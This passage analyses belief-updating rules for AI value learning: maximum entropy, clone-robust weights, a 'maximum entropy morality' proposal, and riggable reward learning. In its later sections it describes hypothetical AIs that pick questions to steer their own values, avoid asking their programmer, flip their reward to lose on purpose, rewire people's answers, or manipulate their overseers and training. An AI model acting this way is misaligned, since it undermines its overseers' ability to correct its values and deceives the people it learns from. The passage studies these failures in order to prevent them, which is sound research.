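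The weights can also change in odd ways. In an example from Procaccia and colleagues, three answers lie at corners of a square, and the one at the top right has a weight of 0.375. Adding a near-copy slightly to its left gives the copy 0.395 and leaves the original with 0.025. As the copy moves closer, the original's weight shrinks towards zero, but if the two coincide, they share their region equally. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) criticise this jump in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*. The jump doesn't undermine the proof, which concerns the rewards, but it would matter to anyone who used the weights directly, for example to combine several tests of an AI model into one score.

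Berriaud and Wattenhofer also show that no weighting can have every property one might want. If there is one answer on its own and a tight cluster of three others, it seems fair to give the cluster the weight of a single answer, 1/2, and to give answers equal weight if their distances to the others don't distinguish them. If the three are equally far apart, each gets 1/6. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, the third gets 1/4 and the other two get 1/8 each. These weights stay the same however small the cluster is, so almost identical answers can have very different weights. They drop the requirement that the cluster's total stay fixed and require only that adding a near-copy not affect distant answers. They let the user choose how to measure distance.

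### Whether the dependence is a flaw

Halpern and Koller's theorems show that every procedure that draws substantial conclusions from weak information depends on the list of possibilities. It is therefore hard to treat this dependence as a decisive objection to maximum entropy, as critics often have. The dependence gives an assistant no reason to prefer conditioning to minimum relative entropy, since both start from a prior. It does count against using a uniform prior just because the list has three entries.

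An assistant could avoid the problem by concluding only what its constraints entail, since splitting "long" into two options would not change its range of 0.5 to 0.75 for long answers. But it could not then assume that seemingly irrelevant facts are irrelevant. In Halpern and Koller's example, a learner knows that at least 90% of birds fly, but entailment lets it conclude nothing useful about whether red birds fly.

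Some defenders reply that the dependence is reasonable. Jaeger reports that Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská, who had derived maximum entropy from rationality principles, argued in 1997 that the choice between "life" and "plant or animal life" is relevant information. Halpern and Koller see some support for this view in their results and compare it to machine learning, where no system can generalise without some bias. The reply is plausible if whoever wrote the list knew the subject. For example, a developer may list two kinds of long answer because users often ask for both.

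But many lists of possibilities depend on the agent's equipment. Halpern and Koller imagine two agents with different sensors that haven't observed anything yet. If their vocabularies determine their beliefs, they may disagree about how far away a tree is, and each would change its mind if they swapped sensors. An assistant has the same fault if its beliefs about a user shift when a software update adds a formatting option. Carrying the old prior over to the new list prevents that shift, but doesn't show that the first list was good.

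Halpern and Koller's middle position is that conclusions should survive a change from one reasonable description to another, which means the developer has to justify the list of possibilities. For beliefs about a user, the justification can come from evidence about other users, such as how often they want long answers of either kind. For the commuter, it depends on which routes she sees as real alternatives, and the assistant can learn something about that by watching whether her choices change when a new route opens. For a reward function learned from many people, the developer also has to decide which alternatives an answer should compete against. People's comparisons don't settle that, because whether the blunt or the friendly answer wins depends on the alternatives.

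## A proposal to update moral uncertainty by minimum relative entropy

A list of possibilities is even harder to justify when its entries are moral theories. Maximum entropy morality, a proposal from August 2026, would have an AI spread its credence over many value systems and revise that credence by minimum relative entropy. The AI would protect the conditions in which people can keep working out what is good. Meanwhile, it would act on its whole range of moral uncertainty rather than obey one person or pursue one fixed account of what is good.

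Fixed constitutional constraints would require the AI to avoid irreversible choices, record how and why its values changed, and prevent any single agent from dominating the others. It would also have to leave people room to experiment, guarantee basic rights to everyone who already has moral standing, and let people reach their own moral conclusions. Within these limits, its credences would move only as far as new moral data require. This rule is meant to keep the AI from becoming more certain than its data justify, not to keep entropy high for its own sake.

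The proposal is to measure relative entropy from the AI's current credences, so each update starts from the result of the previous one, though someone still has to choose the first distribution.

Moral data can be data points, which favour some theories over others as in ordinary Bayesian updating, or constraints, which directly restrict the probability distribution over theories. A data point is also a constraint in Giffin and Caticha's derivation of Bayes's rule, but that derivation needs joint probabilities for hypotheses and observations. Applying it to ethics would therefore require a probability, under each moral theory, that people recoil from a certain thought experiment, for example. Restricting the distribution directly requires no such probabilities, which makes it attractive for ethics.

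The proposal has several gaps, which its proponent acknowledges. Moral data might include stated preferences, expressions of suffering, thought experiments and research on consciousness, but what should count depends on unresolved questions about the nature of morality. The space of hypotheses is also undefined, and using every possible moral theory would be unworkable. A real system might have only a vague sense of its uncertainty, with no exact distribution to update. Many near-identical theories could also outweigh a rival, as near-copies of an answer can.

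Finally, a person or the AI itself could select or fabricate moral data to steer the AI. The suggested safeguards are independent checks on the data, a log that lets people reverse mistaken updates, and a barrier between the part of the AI that updates its values and the part that acts on them.

### Four value hypotheses

Suppose an AI is unsure whether welfare or freedom matters most, and whether animals count morally or only humans do. It starts with a credence of 0.5 in welfare. If welfare matters most, it thinks the odds are 1:4 that animals count. A panel of philosophers then tells it that those odds should be 3:1. Its new credences depend on how it treats the statement:

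| Treatment of the statement | Welfare, animals count | Welfare, humans only | Freedom, animals count | Freedom, humans only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the statement | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Minimum relative entropy | 0.249 | 0.083 | 0.267 | 0.401 |
| Correction to what welfare implies | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Evidence against "welfare, humans only" | 0.158 | 0.053 | 0.316 | 0.474 |

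The second row uses the same calculation as Judy Benjamin's case. The AI's credence in welfare falls from 0.5 to 0.332. Judy's credence in Red fell much less because her old odds were much closer to the new ones.

As with Judy's officer, the right response depends on what the panel learned. Perhaps the philosophers noticed that the usual arguments for welfare are based on the capacity to suffer, which animals share. This clarifies what the welfare view implies without giving any reason to doubt it, so the third row is right. Or they may have found an objection that applies only to "welfare, humans only" and is a twelfth as probable under that theory as under the others. Conditioning on the objection gives the last row, where credence in welfare is 0.211. The minimum relative entropy update differs from both of these rows.

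The panel might also have been reporting a survey in which three-quarters of people who put welfare first said that animals count. That would be a fact about opinions, so the AI would also need a view about how opinions bear on what is right.

Even if an independent validator confirmed that the panel was real and sincere, the AI could still choose the wrong row. Somebody who wanted the AI to care less about welfare could do this without lying, by giving it a series of accurate details about what welfare implies.

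### How long a constraint lasts

The AI also has to know whether the 3:1 odds still apply when it learns something else. Suppose it starts from the second row and gets new evidence that is three times as probable if only humans count. If the panel's statement was a one-off correction, the AI conditions on the evidence, so the odds within welfare become even and its credence in welfare falls to 0.253. If the constraint remains in force, the odds return to 3:1 and its credence in welfare falls further, to 0.229. Under a permanent constraint, evidence about animals therefore cannot change what the AI thinks welfare implies, and lowers its credence in welfare instead. This would lock in a moral opinion, which the proposal is supposed to prevent.

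In *Pseudo-Bayesian updating* (2022), Zhao studies the same choice for statements of the form "A is at least as likely as B". The learner has no probabilities for the messages she might receive. In one example, she thinks a die is fair, then hears that a 1 is at least as likely as 3, 4 and 5 combined. Under what Zhao calls the conservative rule, the learner moves just enough probability to make the two sides equal, so 1 gets 1/3 and 3, 4 and 5 get 1/9 each.

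If she then hears that a 3 is at least as likely as a 1, she gives each of them 2/9. The 3, 4 and 5 now have a combined probability of 4/9, so the first statement no longer holds. If she hears the statements in the opposite order, the one comparing the 3 and the 1 fails instead. Zhao calls this recency bias and shows that repeating the statements may reduce it. Under the alternative, radical rule, she gives the 1 a probability of 2/3 and the 3, 4 and 5 a probability of zero, so no later message can make the first statement false.

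Maximum entropy morality would need something like the radical rule for its constitution and a revisable rule for everything else. Every message would therefore need a label showing whether it is part of the constitution, and whoever controls the labels would have a great deal of power over the AI's values.

### Choosing which questions to ask

An AI that works with people can often choose which messages it receives. Suppose it can ask the panel, "If welfare matters most, what are the odds that animals count?" Under minimum relative entropy, every reply except 1:4 lowers its credence that welfare matters most. That credence falls to 0.332 after a reply of 3:1, 0.444 after 1:1 and 0.477 after 1:19.

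Suppose the AI has a plan worth 10 points if freedom matters most and nothing if welfare does. The plan's expected value is 5 before the AI asks the panel, and rises to 6.7 after a reply of 3:1, 5.6 after 1:1 or 5.2 after 1:19. If the AI judges its options by the credences it will have afterwards, it gains by asking, whatever the panel thinks. If its best plan served welfare, it would gain by avoiding the question. Neither involves deception, so a rule against manipulating people would not prevent either.

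An AI that conditions on the reply has no such incentive, because its expected credence after the reply equals its current credence, a property called conservation of expected evidence. The Friedman–Shimony theorem showed that minimum relative entropy lacks this property when updating on stated averages. This is a flaw in the AI's beliefs even if it only listens, and if it chooses its questions, it also has a reason to ask some and avoid others.

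Judging plans by current credences causes a different problem, which Stuart Armstrong described in the blog post *Cake, or death!* (2012). An agent gives equal credence to two value systems, one that awards a point for each cake it gives someone and one that awards a point for each death it causes. It can produce either one cake or three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer which system is right. If it asks, it is equally likely to produce one cake or three deaths. By its current credences these are worth 0.5 and 1.5, an average of 1. If it doesn't ask, it can produce three deaths, worth 1.5, so it chooses not to ask.

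The agent does better if it scores each outcome by the value system that the programmer's answer would support. Asking is then worth 1 or 3, an average of 2, so it asks. But if the agent deduces that the programmer would say "cake", asking is worth only 1, while staying silent keeps its credences even, so that three deaths are still worth 1.5. A Bayesian who knew what the programmer would say, and trusted the answer, would already be certain that cake was right. This agent changes its credence only when it hears the answer, so it chooses not to ask.

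The post's remedy is to require that, for every action a and every value system u,

E[credence in u after a] = current credence in u

Armstrong's later paper, *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), traced such behaviour to a conflict between learning future values and following current ones, and gave an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

### Riggable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turn the requirement into a definition. In their model, an agent ends up with probabilities for different reward functions that depend on its complete history h of actions and observations. Let e(h) be the average of the reward functions, weighted by those probabilities. The learning process is unriggable if, from any point onwards,

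Σ P(h | π) e(h)

is the same for every policy π the agent could follow. Otherwise it is riggable. An AI that updates on the panel's replies by minimum relative entropy is riggable, because its expected credence in welfare is 0.5 if it doesn't ask and lower if it does, unless it is certain that the reply will be 1:4.

A stronger condition is that the process be uninfluenceable, meaning that the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment and the agent's observations are evidence about those facts. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, any unriggable process has the same expected rewards as some uninfluenceable one.

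The main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Banking offers easier rewards. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable. If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals the same fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but influenceable. The child can't make "banker" more likely, but which parent the child asks can still change the outcome.

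Armstrong and colleagues simulated this on a small grid. An agent could collect money, worth 10 if banking was the right career, or a stethoscope, worth 1 if medicine was. Each turn cost 0.1. The standard agent accepted the first answer it received and stayed undecided if it asked nobody. A "counterfactual" agent took the right career to be whatever the mother would say if asked, whether or not it asked her. The table shows each agent's expected reward, using the mother's answer as the standard:

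| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its own estimate | Its actual reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same answer | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

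In the first row, the standard agent makes a trip to hear an answer it could already predict, even though going straight to the money would have been better under both reward functions. In the second row, it avoids both parents because either would tell it to become a doctor.

A developer can make any learning process uninfluenceable, as with the counterfactual agent, by fixing in advance which policy's results define the right reward. The developer could likewise fix a list of moral questions and tell the AI to use the credences it would have after asking exactly those. The AI would then gain nothing by asking other questions. But if it updated by minimum relative entropy, the questions on the list would still shift its credences in a predictable direction.

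Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, so developers must settle a lot beforehand to make one uninfluenceable. This is awkward for a proposal meant to leave moral questions open.

### Manipulation that leaves the average unchanged

Conserving expected evidence does not rule out every kind of manipulation. Another of Armstrong's posts, *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* (2016), describes an AI that learns values by questioning people. It could build a robot that rewires them at random to give one answer or the other. Or it could predict their answers and rewire them to say the opposite. If both answers were equally likely at first, neither scheme changes the AI's expected credences.

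Such an AI can still gain by changing its reward function. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The two reward functions remain equally likely, so the process is unriggable, but the agent still reverses the reward because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

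Ordinary Bayesian value learning avoids these schemes by treating a person's values as fixed before the AI acts, so changing her answers doesn't change what is right. This works only if the AI has a good model of how her answers depend on her values. For example, an AI that assumes people are always sincere would conclude that someone who praises it at gunpoint enjoys being threatened.

There may be no fixed moral values for an AI to learn about. Maximum entropy morality takes no position on whether moral truth is independent of what people believe. If it is, moral data can be evidence about something the AI cannot influence. But if what is right depends partly on what people come to believe, an AI that affects their beliefs also affects what is right, so it would need a separate standard for which influences are acceptable.

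### Updates that are not conditioning

Moral change often doesn't look like conditioning. A person may change her mind after thinking through an argument, without observing anything new. Abram Demski's *Radical Probabilism* (2020) explains a philosophy of Richard Jeffrey's that allows for this. The usual betting argument for conditioning assumes that the bookmaker knows how the learner will update. If nobody can predict the update, the argument fails, and almost any single change of belief can be rational.

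Radical probabilism still requires that a learner's beliefs eventually settle down and that they conserve expected evidence, meaning that the learner's current credence equals its expected future credence. Skyrms (2006), in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, derives this second requirement, the martingale property, from coherence over time without assuming any particular model of belief change. The drift in minimum relative entropy is therefore not allowed under radical probabilism, because the AI can foresee its direction.

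*Radical Probabilism* also recommends that experts report the strength of their evidence instead of their final credences. In its example, a metallurgist's tests favour an earthly origin for an artefact by 4:1, and an anthropologist's favour an alien one by 2:1. Someone who began at 3:1 for an earthly origin multiplies the ratios and ends at 6:1, whatever order the reports arrive in. This assumes the two kinds of evidence are independent. The moral panel could report that its objection counts against "welfare, humans only" by 12:1. The AI could then combine the objection with later evidence without deciding whether a constraint still applied.

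A geometric account of updating offers another alternative. The learner imagines drawing the true world from her old credences p, and picks the permitted distribution q that gives the true world the highest probability on a geometric average. She therefore maximises

Π q(w)^p(w)

This is the same as minimising reversed relative entropy. To learn an event, she requires its probability to be at least b and lets b approach 1, which gives ordinary conditioning. The account also covers facts that are neither events nor averages, such as the independence of two questions. If the AI learns that the question about animals is independent of the choice between welfare and freedom, its four credences become 0.15, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.35. Its credence in welfare stays at 0.5 and its credence that animals count at 0.3. Minimising relative entropy in the usual direction would lower its credence that animals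 count to 0.290.

For the panel's 3:1 odds, the geometric account gives the third row of the table, with welfare still at 0.5. Zhao's conservative rule is equivalent to the geometric account. Zhao describes the rule as minimising Kullback–Leibler divergence, but it leaves the probabilities of rolling a 2 and a 6 on the die at 1/6 each, whereas minimising the divergence in the usual direction would raise each to 0.183.

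Under both accounts, an AI can still expect, before it asks a question, that the answer will raise a particular credence, which gives it a reason to choose its questions strategically. If it asks whether the two moral questions are independent, "yes" raises its credence in "welfare, animals count" from 0.1 to 0.15. "No" leaves that credence at 0.1, because its credences already treat the questions as related. In Zhao's example, learning that a 1 is at least as likely as a 3, 4 or 5 combined doubles the probability of a 1. Learning that a 1 is less likely changes nothing, because one of Zhao's axioms requires a learner to keep her credences when she hears what she already believes.

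Conditioning avoids this by treating the expected answer as evidence too. If the AI thinks each answer about independence is equally likely, and "yes" would raise its credence from 0.1 to 0.15, then "no" must lower it to 0.05.

Demski's *Legitimate Deliberation* (2025) considers an AI that completely trusts its future beliefs and so already believes whatever it expects to believe later. If it expects people to train it to shut down, it starts preparing to shut down. But it also trusts beliefs it would acquire by manipulating those people or taking over its own training. Demski therefore argues that an AI should trust only beliefs it would reach by legitimate means, and suspects that no simple theory will define those means. An AI trained this way would have to learn from people what counts as legitimate, and it could try to influence that training too.
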